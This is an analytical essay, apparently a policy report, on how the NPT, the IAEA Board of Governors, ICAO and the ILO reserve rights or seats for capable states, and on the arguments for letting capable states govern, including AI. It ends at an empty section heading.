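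The five therefore share their veto with the other Parties on the Board. The Board has 35 seats, so most of the states that can block an amendment are non-nuclear-weapon States. Those states lose the power when they leave the Board, whereas the five keep it for as long as they remain in the treaty. Admitting India as a nuclear-weapon State would require an amendment to Article IX(3), which any one of the five could block.

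For most purposes, the five nuclear powers do not run the NPT. All the Parties take part in the review conferences, which examine how the treaty is working, and a majority of them can call one every five years. A majority of the Parties also had the power to decide on extending the treaty, with no special role for the five. The conferences try to adopt their final documents by consensus, so Iran can prevent agreement as easily as the United States can. The treaty's entry into force required ratification by only three of the five (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which the text names) and by forty other states.

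### What the other states received in return

The non-nuclear-weapon States agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for promises about technology and disarmament, and regular opportunities to ask whether the nuclear powers were keeping those promises. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits the Parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

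The disarmament promise took much longer to negotiate. The early American and Soviet drafts mentioned disarmament only in their preambles. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, asked for a binding article in March 1966, but the August 1967 draft still had none. Mexico then proposed an article listing specific aims, including the destruction of all existing stocks. The co-chairs used the Mexican text as a model in January 1968 but left out the list. Sweden obtained stronger wording on nuclear disarmament and on ending the arms race soon. Romania asked for concrete measures within five years, but the Soviet Union refused.

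In its final form, Article VI commits every Party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It contains no numbers, no deadline and no penalty. Timerbaev notes that the International Court of Justice unanimously held, in a 1996 advisory opinion, that there is an obligation to conclude such negotiations as well as hold them. But an advisory opinion does not bind states, and the court set no timetable.

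Limiting the treaty's duration was another way to put pressure on the nuclear powers. Washington and Moscow wanted a permanent treaty. In 1965 Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had suggested that the non-nuclear states give up nuclear weapons for a fixed period while they waited to see if the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Non-aligned members of the committee objected that this would bind the non-nuclear states without requiring anything of the nuclear powers. In 1967 Italy proposed a treaty that would renew automatically except for states that gave notice, and West Germany wanted renewal every five years.

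The compromise was a first term of 25 years, after which a majority of the Parties would extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but could not choose to end it. When the Parties met in 1995 to decide, many developing countries feared that an indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals for good. They accepted it as part of a package that included stronger reviews, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The package had enough support that the Parties did not need to vote. By accepting it, the non-nuclear states gave up their one scheduled chance to withhold a long extension.

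### How far the nuclear powers kept their side

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their strategic weapons in 1972, abolished a category of missiles in 1987 and agreed to cut their strategic forces in 1991. Timerbaev puts their combined arsenals at the height of the Cold War at 60,000 to 80,000 warheads. The New START treaty of 2011 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, not counting those in storage. It has now expired, and the United States withdrew from the 1987 agreement in 2019. Britain made cuts of its own, but as of 1999 Britain, France and China had not begun to negotiate reductions.

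The principles adopted in 1995 called for a treaty banning all nuclear tests and for negotiations to end the production of fissile material for weapons. The test ban opened for signature the next year but is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Negotiations on fissile material had not started by 1999. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon States made a stronger written commitment, an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, but again set no date.

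Timerbaev writes that the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 1995 failed to agree on a final document because of disputes over Article VI, especially testing. The Arms Control Association's timeline does list final documents for 1980 and 1990, presumably because those conferences adopted procedural reports without an agreed review of the treaty. In 2017, 122 states took a different approach and adopted a separate Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with one vote against and one abstention. All five nuclear-weapon States oppose it.

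The promise on technology lost some of its value in 2008. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, agreed to allow nuclear trade with India even though India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. Non-nuclear-weapon States had accepted a permanent ban on nuclear weapons partly to gain access to civilian technology, and India now had that access without accepting the ban.

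The nuclear powers kept part of the bargain. There are far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, and the negotiations that Article VI requires took place. But two of the five countries made most of the cuts, and the agreements behind those cuts have largely lapsed. The non-nuclear states' obligations were precise and permanent while the nuclear powers' were vague, so violations were easy to prove only against non-nuclear states.

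### India's refusal

India argued publicly that the treaty was discriminatory. Its representative in Geneva, M. A. Husain, called the rules on peaceful nuclear explosions "atomic apartheid". India complained that the treaty stopped new countries from acquiring nuclear weapons ("horizontal" proliferation) but allowed the existing nuclear powers to build as many as they liked ("vertical" proliferation). It also objected that only the non-nuclear states faced inspections.

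Government papers from April 1968 contain another reason. *NPT@50*, from the New Delhi research institute IDSA, discusses three of them. In a note of 11 April, Husain treated the decision not to sign as already made and discussed how to present it. He advised against proposing amendments, because that might imply that India was committing itself to sign. He also advised against overemphasizing the threat from China, because that might lead the nuclear powers to offer more security guarantees and strengthen the demand at home for an Indian bomb.

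Husain privately doubted some of his government's best-known arguments. He thought it hard to justify putting disarmament measures into a treaty about the spread of weapons, and he called the distinction between peaceful and military explosives "scientifically untenable". He still recommended keeping the argument about vertical proliferation, because it would justify the refusal to sign. A week later, a committee of senior officials agreed that India should vote for improvements to the disarmament clauses and then say they did not go far enough.

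On 20 April P. N. Haksar, secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, turned this advice into instructions for India's representative at the United Nations. In his covering note he proposed judging the treaty by India's interests, and the instructions mentioned keeping India's options open and its right to possess nuclear weapons. China had tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, so the treaty would leave it free to enlarge its arsenal. India had missed the cut-off and would have to give up the option of building its own in response.

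Gandhi had already said something similar in private. A report from the American embassy in New Delhi, published in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), describes her conversation with Canada's High Commissioner in late 1967. It says that, with China and Pakistan nearby, she "foresaw no alternative but to keep open her option" on producing nuclear weapons. The words are the embassy's summary of what Canadian diplomats had told it, but they fit the Indian papers closely.

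IDSA concludes that India used idealism as cover for its national interest. The documents support this as an account of how officials planned the refusal, but they do not disprove the charge of discrimination, because the treaty did give China a status that India could never obtain. That was also why India had so much to lose by signing. In June 1968 India abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions.

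Other governments had similar complaints. Some Italian officials thought that permanently forgoing nuclear weapons meant permanent "second class" status. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, objected to giving up the nuclear option for 25 years when he could not know how the region would develop. Many Brazilians saw the treaty as an affront to their country's sovereignty, and the government wanted to make peaceful nuclear explosives. Australia joined in 1973, Italy in 1975 and Brazil in 1998. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

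### Whether closing the class kept numbers down

Defenders of the treaty compare early forecasts with what happened. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In the mid-1960s American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to want them. After 1968 only five more countries built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, later gave them up. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although the IAEA considers nearly 30 capable of developing them.

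Closing the class of nuclear-weapon states could have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons because countries base their decisions partly on what their neighbours do. Japanese diplomats told the Americans in 1968 that Pakistan would definitely not sign unless India did. Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, expected a delay by Brazil to cause delays in Argentina and Chile. A government can give up the bomb more easily if it expects its rivals to do the same, and a treaty that gave better legal status to each country that tested a bomb would have weakened that expectation. The researchers Morten Bremer Maerli and Sverre Lodgaard believe there would be many more nuclear-armed states without the treaty. They credit its non-nuclear norm, its inspections and the long effort by the United States and others to win acceptance for it.

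Nobody can observe the world without the NPT, so the comparison rests on forecasts that may have been too high. Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to prevent, and many countries on the early lists might never have built a bomb. The political scientist Etel Solingen credits the regime with some successes but argues that domestic politics, especially leaders' concern for their political survival, may have mattered more.

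Alliances are another explanation. Richard Rosecrance, writing for the State Department in 1968, warned that countries could legally approach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty by developing civilian programmes until a bomb was a short step away. He thought the American military and political presence abroad was the most important restraint, and that withdrawing it could lead even Japan and Australia to build weapons. American pressure ended Taiwan's secret weapons programme in the 1980s. Iraq ran a secret programme despite being a member of the treaty, and it came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

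The evidence also concerns the whole treaty, of which the cut-off date is a small part. Most of the credit may belong to the ban and the inspections. The date mainly ensured that a country could not become exempt from the ban by building a weapon. That mattered, but nobody has shown that any particular government gave up a weapons programme because it could not gain nuclear-weapon-state status.

### The 2026 Review Conference

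The most recent review ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome, the third failure in a row. The immediate cause was a sentence in the draft stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and also wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward for adoption.

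The nuclear-weapon States had already obtained much of what they wanted from the draft on the treaty's main division. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament, despite their public quarrels over arms control. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the last draft dropped the principle, included in the first, that the indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Indefinite possession had been the developing countries' main worry in 1995. The last draft also dropped criticism of the expansion of arsenals and language on no first use.

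The negotiators weakened a proposal to make the five nuclear-weapon States answer to the other Parties as well. Earlier drafts would have required the five to present national reports for discussion in every review cycle. According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), the final draft required this only in the next cycle and in a "private plenary", which probably meant excluding international organisations and civil society. Ireland, speaking for a group that also includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, complained afterwards that the nuclear-weapon States should have shown more flexibility.

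Two accounts differ on how much this division contributed to the failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Elbahtimy, who watched the final day, 22 May, agrees that Iran was the main obstacle but thinks other differences could also have prevented agreement. He adds that the deletions had weakened the text and left many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether it passed.

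The five could remove language they disliked but could not get everything they wanted. The United States tried to delete text supporting the test-ban treaty, but the large majority of states that favour the ban kept it in. On the last afternoon, the United States also proposed saving the paragraphs on the review process by adopting them as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, Russia and China opposed it, and the president found no consensus. The next review conference is due in 2031.

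## The IAEA Board: seats for the most advanced states

Each summer the IAEA's Board of Governors designates the states that will hold 13 of its 35 seats for the following year. These states are supposed to be the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". Unlike nuclear-weapon State status, the designated seats are in principle open to latecomers.

The Board approves safeguards agreements, under which the agency inspects nuclear facilities, and it supervises the inspections. It also examines the budget and considers applications for membership, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a profile by the American nonprofit NTI. In *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development*, Fyhr (2024) considers the Board by far the agency's most important policy-making body in practice, partly because the General Conference normally meets only once a year.

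### Ten seats worldwide, plus regional leaders

Under Article VI.A.1 of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, "including the production of source materials", which are mainly natural uranium and thorium. The designated members must include at least one from each of eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. If none of the ten is in an area, the Board adds that area's most advanced member. A state can therefore qualify by being the most advanced in an area with very little nuclear industry.

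The number of designated seats depends on which areas the ten most advanced states are in. If all ten came from three of the eight areas, the other five areas would each get a seat and the total would be 15.

A designated member serves for one year, and the Board can choose it again any number of times. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, and they cannot win the same category of seat twice in a row. Every area except North America has a quota of these elected seats.

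Designated members have one vote each, like every other Board member, and no veto. Most decisions need only a simple majority of those voting. The Board usually tries to reach consensus, although Fyhr notes that votes have become more common in recent years. The main advantage of a designated seat is that its holder can stay on the Board, while elected members have to leave and wait for another turn. In 1977 Pakistan put the average interval between turns at more than nine years for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia.

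The 13 also make up slightly more than a third of the Board. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, so they could defeat it by voting together. In 1985 Belgium argued that no revision of the Board's membership could succeed unless it preserved the "blocking third".

### The negotiations of 1955–56

In 1955 the United States circulated a draft statute that proposed a Board of 16. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five to other leading producers and contributors, and six to elected members. Israel commented that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

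Mayhew found objections from several other governments in the agency's archives. Burma feared a monopoly by a few countries, and Denmark "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Egypt argued that if superiority in atomic energy was to be the criterion, the states that claimed it should have to prove it. The final Statute contains no such requirement. A candidate for a designated seat at the IAEA does not have to submit anything, unlike an applicant for consultative status in Antarctica, which has to submit a file on its research.

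Belgium wanted seats for the producers of raw material, "without whom there would be no Agency". Its claim rested on uranium from the Congo, then a Belgian colony. Niger made a similar argument on behalf of developing countries in 1977, saying it would be absurd if the regions that included the main uranium producers could not make themselves heard on the Board.

In March 1956 India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrially advanced countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" in the past. But India was the first to propose eight geographical regions, which the negotiators adopted with small changes. This arrangement gave India a designated seat as the most advanced state in South Asia.

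Twelve states negotiated the draft: Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Portugal, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States. Eleven of them received designated seats on the first Board, and the Statute named Belgium as one of four producers eligible for such a seat in later years. Japan and Sweden were the only designated members from outside the group. Because the test was undefined, it was unlikely to exclude any of the twelve. The overlap does not prove that they designed the test for their own benefit, since some of them probably took part because they were already important in the nuclear field.

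A conference of 86 states considered the draft in New York in autumn 1956. The Philippines proposed turning the seats for producers and for suppliers of technical assistance into elected ones, but did not press for a vote. Proposals to guarantee more elected seats for Africa and the Middle East failed.

### The Boards of 1957 and 2025–26

A preparatory commission chose the first designated members in 1957, because there was no outgoing Board to do it.

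| How members got their seats | First Board, 1957 | Board of 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Designated as most advanced | Worldwide: Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States. Regional: Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa | Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, United Kingdom, United States |
| Designated as producers of source material or suppliers of technical assistance | Czechoslovakia, Portugal, Sweden | None (category abolished in 1973) |
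| Elected by the General Conference | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, South Korea, Turkey | Argentina, Belgium, Chile, Colombia, Egypt, Georgia, Ghana, Italy, Jordan, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Morocco, Niger, Pakistan, Peru, Philippines, Portugal, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Togo, Venezuela |
| Total | 23 | 35 |

The more recent names come from the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) and its announcement of the full Board (IAEA, 2025).

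Most of the growth came from two amendments. The first, in force from 1963, added two elected seats. The second, in force from 1973, abolished the producers' category, increased the worldwide group from five to nine and raised the number of elected seats to 22. Designated members fell from 57% of the Board in 1957 to 35% in 1973. During the talks on the second amendment, the United States acknowledged that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members". Pakistan proposed that if there had to be permanent seats, they should go openly to the nuclear-weapon States, but few others supported the idea.

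The agency's membership grew faster than the Board. In 1957 the Board had 23 seats for 60 member states, enough for 38% of them. By September 2023 the agency had 178 members, and the Board had seats for about a fifth of them.

All ten states designated as most advanced in 1957 also held designated seats in 2025–26, counting Russia as the successor to the Soviet Union. Since 2015 Iran has complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". The pattern fits that description, but several of the ten have had large nuclear industries throughout. Other cases are harder to judge. Australia has never had a nuclear power plant, though it mines a great deal of uranium and has few rivals in its region. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023 but was still a designated member in 2025–26. It enriches uranium and does nuclear research, so whether it counts as one of the most advanced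 states might depend on how broadly the test is drawn.

The Latin American seat gives clearer evidence that the Board does not simply rank states by technology. Brazil held it in 1957 and Argentina in 1963. IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1969) records that Brazil was back by that year, and IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1970) records that Argentina replaced it a year later. Brazil had returned by 1973. NTI's membership lists imply that Argentina held the seat in 2023–24, and Brazil held it again by 2025–26. It is more plausible that the two countries take turns than that they overtook each other technologically so often.

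Something similar may be happening in Western Europe. Finland appears to have held a designated seat in 2023–24, immediately after two years in an elected one, and the Netherlands made the same move in 2025. The ban on consecutive terms applies only within a category of elected seat, so both countries could stay on the Board without a break.

### Attempts to measure "most advanced"

The Statute does not define the phrase or require the Board to explain its choices. The Board's 1957 memorandum separated the worldwide leaders from the regional ones, but Mayhew notes that later memoranda dropped the distinction. The 2025–26 list would fit the formula if Australia, Brazil and South Africa were the regional leaders and the other ten were the most advanced worldwide, but the Board did not confirm this.

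Some governments proposed more definite tests. In 1969 Belgium suggested considering a country's capacity to generate nuclear power and its ability to carry out the stages of the fuel cycle, from mining uranium to managing waste. In 1982 Spain proposed giving the designated seats to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, according to figures the agency had verified. The number of these seats would have grown with the agency's membership.

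Spain's rule would have been easy to apply, but it would have ignored uranium mining, research and medical uses of radiation, and a country that phased out nuclear power would have lost its claim to a seat. Spain's 1985 proposal instead set a fixed number of designated seats for each area, 20 in all, on a Board of 44. The Soviet Union saw no sufficient reason for such a radical change, and the proposal went no further.

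A working group chaired by Brazil considered how to divide the whole Board, including the elected seats, among the areas. Its 1988 report described six possible yardsticks: the number of member states in each area, population, development of nuclear power, nuclear research capability, production of source material and financial contributions to the agency. The group concluded that its analysis showed "the futility of adopting any single factor". Different yardsticks would have favoured different areas. Counting member states, for example, would have helped Africa, while counting reactors would have helped Western Europe.

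The Board returned to the designated seats in June 1995, when it asked an expert group open to all members to work out criteria for them. The group's list, attached to IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), had seven headings:

1. nuclear reactors
2. source material and the fuel cycle
3. radiation protection and nuclear safety
4. research and development
5. nuclear applications, such as medicine and agriculture
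6. contribution to international collaboration
7. safeguards and non-proliferation

Each heading had several indicators, which the group sorted by how easily they could be measured. Some were quantities, such as the number of power reactors, patents or researchers with doctorates, or the tonnage of spent fuel reprocessed each year. Others needed a yes-or-no answer or a grade, such as whether a country could design and build its own reactors. The group thought a few, including "commitment to universal nuclear disarmament", would be difficult to evaluate at all.

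Members could dispute even the countable indicators. The list included both total generating capacity and capacity per person, and a small country with several reactors could do badly on the first and very well on the second. Members also disagreed about whether to include financial contributions and the heading on safeguards and non-proliferation. One indicator under that heading was NPT membership, which would have counted against India, a designated member that had refused to join the treaty.

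The group found fairly broad support for its criteria but could not agree on how much weight each should have. Without agreed weights, two countries could accept the same criteria and the same data and still disagree about which of them deserved the seat. Suppose that country A scores 9 out of 10 for reactors and 2 for the fuel cycle, while country B scores 4 and 8. If reactors count for 60% and the fuel cycle for 40%, A wins by 6.2 to 5.6. If the weights are reversed, B wins by 6.4 to 4.8.

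In April 1997 the Board's chairman proposed using the list as guidelines without weights, because he doubted that agreement on weights was necessary "or perhaps even possible". Candidates would have argued from the same indicators, but each could still have emphasised those on which it did best. His package would also have enlarged the Board to 41 seats and assigned every member state to an area, and he insisted that all the parts take effect together. It failed after the African Group proposed its own amendment, while Morocco's rival text was also still under discussion. Mayhew reports that nobody has made a comparable attempt to define the criteria since.

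### Making room for China

China joined the agency in 1984 with an obvious claim to a designated seat. The Statute then provided seats for the nine most advanced members worldwide, so a strict ranking would have meant removing one of them unless China took a regional seat. Instead, the Board recommended, "unanimously and even without any discussion", raising the number to ten, and the General Conference agreed the same year.

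China took its seat in 1984, before the amendment was in force, evidently because the members did not want to wait for enough ratifications. Mayhew dates the amendment's entry into force to 1990, although Fyhr cites an edition of the Statute "as amended up to 28 December 1989".

By then, states in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia had been asking for more elected seats for seven years. Pakistan warned that refusing a modest increase would lead to demands for a much larger one. Canada questioned whether it was proper to reconsider elected seats so soon after adding a designated one. China's case was easier because its importance was hard to dispute and no existing member had to give anything up. The Board added a seat, which avoided the competition between newcomers and established members that a relative standard is supposed to create.

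### South Africa and the African seat

South Africa held a designated seat on the first Board and still held one in 1973. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt in its place because other African states strongly objected to apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation and white minority rule. South Africa was still ahead of Egypt in nuclear technology. It was a major uranium producer and was developing its own method of enrichment, while Egypt had only a small research reactor.

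Article VI.A.1 gives the Board no power to exclude a state for its conduct, so the Board formally had to treat Egypt as the most advanced member in Africa. That was very hard to defend on technical grounds. The political case was much stronger, because the regional seats are also meant to represent each area, and South Africa could hardly represent the rest of the continent.

South Africa returned to the African group after apartheid ended and has since regained its designated seat. In 1996 Morocco's ambassador called South Africa's return "a fine example" for Israel to follow in relations with its neighbours.

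Russia, by contrast, has kept its designated seat during its war against Ukraine. The cases differ because Russia has a strong claim to be among the ten most advanced members worldwide and has no obvious substitute. Still, the 1977 decision shows that a majority of the Board can turn a technical test into a judgement about conduct.

### The 1999 amendment

After more than two decades of talks, the General Conference agreed on 1 October 1999 to enlarge the Board to 43 members. Designated seats would increase from 13 to 18 and elected seats from 22 to 25. The designated members' share of seats would rise from 37% to 42%, although the campaign for enlargement had begun with demands for more elected seats.

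The amendment was still not in force in 2026. It must meet two conditions:

- Two-thirds of the agency's member states must accept it.
- The Board must adopt a list that assigns every member state to one of the eight areas, and the General Conference must confirm it. Each step needs the support of 90% of those present and voting.

By 2025 only 68 states had accepted the amendment, and it needed 120. Eight of them had accepted it since 2017, an average of one a year. At that rate, reaching 120 would take another 52 years, and the number required, which was 96 in 2007, keeps rising as the agency admits new members.

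The list may be an even greater obstacle. The main difficulty is that the Arab Group did not want Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a comprehensive peace. In 1997 the Board's chairman suggested that Israel promise not to seek a seat for four years after his package took effect. In 1999 Slovenia, then chairing the Board, proposed raising the majority needed for the General Conference's approval from two-thirds to 90%, and requiring consensus in the affected areas for any later change to the list. These safeguards helped the amendment pass but also made it much easier for a small group of states to stop it from taking effect.

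Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed. Some said the mere existence of one would be too sensitive, while others said there were several.

Without a list, states that no area group will accept cannot stand for election to the Board, and 12 were in this position in September 2026. Kazakhstan was in the same position until recently, though it had been trying to join a group for more than 30 years. In 2025 it threatened to run against the Philippines for a Far East seat, and the Far East group admitted it after intensive negotiations. Kazakhstan is the world's largest uranium producer, but leading in one of the activities that Article VI.A.1 names had not been enough even to let it compete for an elected seat.

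### Ranked seats in aviation and labour

Two other international organisations reserve seats for leading states, but they differ from the IAEA in who decides which states qualify. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for international flights. Under Article 50 of its founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention, its governing Council must adequately represent the "States of chief importance in air transport". It must also include states that contribute most to air navigation facilities and states from all the major regions. The convention does not define chief importance either. But the Assembly, where every member has a vote, elects the Council every three years, so the states already on the Council cannot reappoint themselves.

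The difference mattered for Russia, which in 2022, several months after it invaded Ukraine, failed to win enough votes to keep its ICAO seat in the category for major air transport states. A vote of the whole membership is more open than a decision by the outgoing members, but it does not base the outcome more on technical criteria.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919 to improve working conditions, originally reserved eight of the 12 government seats on its Governing Body for the members "of chief industrial importance". The organisers of its first conference left India off their list of eight, and India protested. The founding treaty gave the final decision to the Council of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, so India could appeal to a body outside the ILO.

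India pointed to its large industrial workforce, its many merchant seamen and its long railway network. These totals were high partly because India had so many people, and it would have looked much less industrial on measures per head. The dispute lasted until 1922, when the League Council placed India among the eight. Today the ILO's Governing Body makes the choice, but an impartial committee must consider the question first, and a member can appeal to the full conference.

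## Arguments for leaving decisions to capable states

Most of the states that first gained special rights in Antarctica, under the NPT and at the IAEA had helped to write the rules. Their self-interest is a reason for suspicion, but their arguments may still be good. Defenders of capability thresholds mainly argue that capable states could wreck a regime they dislike, that they know the field, that a small group reaches agreement sooner, and that passing a costly test shows commitment.

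### States that could wreck the regime

The argument from consent has three premises:

1. Some states could defeat the purpose of the regime by acting on their own.
2. They will join and stay only if they can block decisions they find intolerable.
3. A regime that includes them on those terms does more good than one without them.

The veto in the UN Security Council is the standard example of a privilege for capable states. At the founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, the great powers argued that nobody could expect them to act on matters of war and peace because of a decision they had opposed. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) treats such privileges as a bargain in which the states an institution depends on most demand more control, and the rest grant it to keep them in.

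They relate this to the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides the gains from cooperation according to what each participant adds. Suppose an agreement is worth 12 in total and needs state A plus at least one of B and C. The three can join in six orders. In each order, the whole 12 goes to the state whose arrival makes the agreement possible. That is A in four of the orders, and B and C in one each, so the average shares are 8, 2 and 2. A also needs a partner, but its share is larger because B and C can replace each other and neither can replace A.

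This prediction concerns bargaining strength, which is different from a right to decide. It has also been only loosely tested. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal asked other researchers to check their predictions in eight case studies, and their concluding article, *Rational Design* (2001), lists only one study that addressed this prediction and gives its support as weak or qualified.

The second premise is the doubtful one, because a state must consent to join a treaty but not necessarily to every later decision. Other members can offer it benefits other than a veto, as the NPT did with peaceful nuclear technology, or let it opt out of particular rules. France and China stayed outside the NPT for its first 22 years, and the treaty survived. A veto also lets powerful states block the regime's decisions when it is most important to restrain them. Within a few years of the San Francisco conference,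 a delegate, apparently Australia's, complained to a United Nations committee that extravagant use of the veto had "paralysed the work of the Security Council".

Defenders can reply that the realistic alternative was worse. The smaller countries at San Francisco tried to limit the veto and mostly failed, according to the University of San Francisco's *The 1945 San Francisco UNCIO Conference*. A year later, one delegate reminded the United Nations General Assembly that the others had been warned to accept a Charter with a veto. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than outside it.

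A capable state's threat to stay out of a treaty is a good argument for giving it a veto when the threat is credible and the regime could not work without that state. Other governments can rarely be sure of either. Even when both conditions hold, the argument supports a veto only over decisions that would drive the state out, and those might not include the budget or the choice of staff.

### Knowledge of the field

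People who have run a reactor or a polar station know things that newcomers do not. If good rules depend on such practical knowledge, and the capable states have most of it, letting those states decide seems sensible. Pannatier defended the Antarctic system partly on these grounds.

But an institution can obtain knowledge without giving a vote to those who supply it. It can hire technical staff, send inspectors or ask a scientific committee for advice. The IMF, for example, collects figures on its members' international payments so that governments do not each have to gather them. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to centralise more work in this way when the facts are uncertain, and two of the three case studies on this point supported that expectation. Many decisions also involve more than facts. A nuclear engineer can estimate the chance of an accident but has no special authority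 on how much risk the neighbours should accept.

In a roundtable by Newman, Debre and colleagues (2022), *Review of Viola, L.A. (2020) The closure of the international system*, the political scientist Debre uses the appeal to knowledge to argue for wider participation. She suggests that efforts against poverty and climate change would work better if the people who work in those fields had an equal seat and voice. In AI, much of the practical knowledge is inside companies, so an argument from knowledge might support seats for engineers and independent researchers rather than a second vote for the governments of the countries where they work.

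Defenders can fairly reply to the point about advice that a government needs some expertise to judge the advice it receives. A country with no AI industry may struggle to tell a sound warning from a self-serving one, and some information is too secret for its holders to share widely. Buchanan and Keohane recognise a related problem between an institution's insiders and everybody else. They argue that publishing raw information is not enough because somebody has to interpret it for the people who will use it, and they rely on outside organisations for much of this interpretation. They also compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, because both refusals are reasons for distrust.

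### The speed of small groups

More decision-makers mean more interests to reconcile. Five states form 10 pairs, 29 states form 406, and 190 states form 17,955. The number of states matters even more when decisions require consensus. Suppose each state has a 98% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is about 90% with five states, 56% with 29 and 2% with 190. If a technology changes quickly, reaching an agreement late may be almost as bad as not reaching one.

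Koremenos and colleagues assume, without testing it, that negotiations become slower as the number of participants grows. They observe that commodity agreements among about forty countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the seven rich countries of the G7. That is consistent with the assumption, though the two kinds of agreement differ in other ways.

Most of the difficulty in the example comes from the consensus rule. If two-thirds of the 190 states were enough, the same proposal would pass almost every time. The European Union moved towards majority voting as it grew. Small groups can also deadlock when members have vetoes, as happens in the Security Council, so a council of a few AI powers might be no quicker than a large assembly that decides by majority vote.

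A fast decision may also achieve little if other countries ignore it. Koremenos and colleagues warn that states left out of an institution might evade or undermine its rules. The need for a small group also does not determine who should belong to it. The IAEA's General Conference elects 22 Board members, which keeps the Board small without requiring those members to pass a test of technological capability.

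One could reply that powerful states would never accept majority voting, so the only way to speed up decisions is to include fewer states. That may be true of a few powerful states, but then the reason to prefer capable states is their power to wreck the regime, and speed adds no separate reason.

### Commitment and the three membership conjectures

A ten-year research programme costs a state much more than a promise does. If only a committed state would pay for one, then paying is evidence of commitment, and the other members can trust that state with decisions.

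The best-known version of this argument is the rational design theory of Koremenos and colleagues. They assume that governments deliberately design institutions to serve their own goals, and they ask which problems lead to which rules. They call their predictions conjectures because they did not derive them formally. Three of these conjectures concern membership. They use that term to include different classes of membership, so it can cover a threshold for voting.

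| Problem the states face | Predicted membership | Findings of the case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement: members have strong reasons to cheat | More restricted | Three against, two of them with qualifications |
| Uncertainty about preferences: nobody knows what the others want | More restricted | Two in favour |
| Distribution: members disagree about who should gain most | More inclusive | Two in favour, one more with qualifications |

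The enforcement conjecture is based on the difficulty of punishing cheats in a large group. If three states cooperate and one keeps breaking the rules, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it. A smaller club avoids this problem and can exclude outsiders from the benefits.

The conjecture about preferences concerns the danger that a state has bad intentions from the start. A government often cannot tell whether a rival is arming for its own security or out of greed. A demanding entry requirement can help if only sincere states will meet it. For instance, the World Trade Organization (WTO) requires applicants to change their domestic economic rules.

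Distribution problems are a reason for a larger membership because it allows more trades. State X may do badly in its dealings with Y but well in those with Z, and so accept the agreement as a whole. States may also worry less about a rival's gains when the rival is one of many members.

These predictions conflict when a regime faces both cheating and a dispute over shares, because the cheating is a reason to have fewer members and the dispute is a reason to have more. Koremenos and colleagues suggest limiting membership to deal with the cheating and adding issues to the negotiation to settle the dispute.

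### What the tests found

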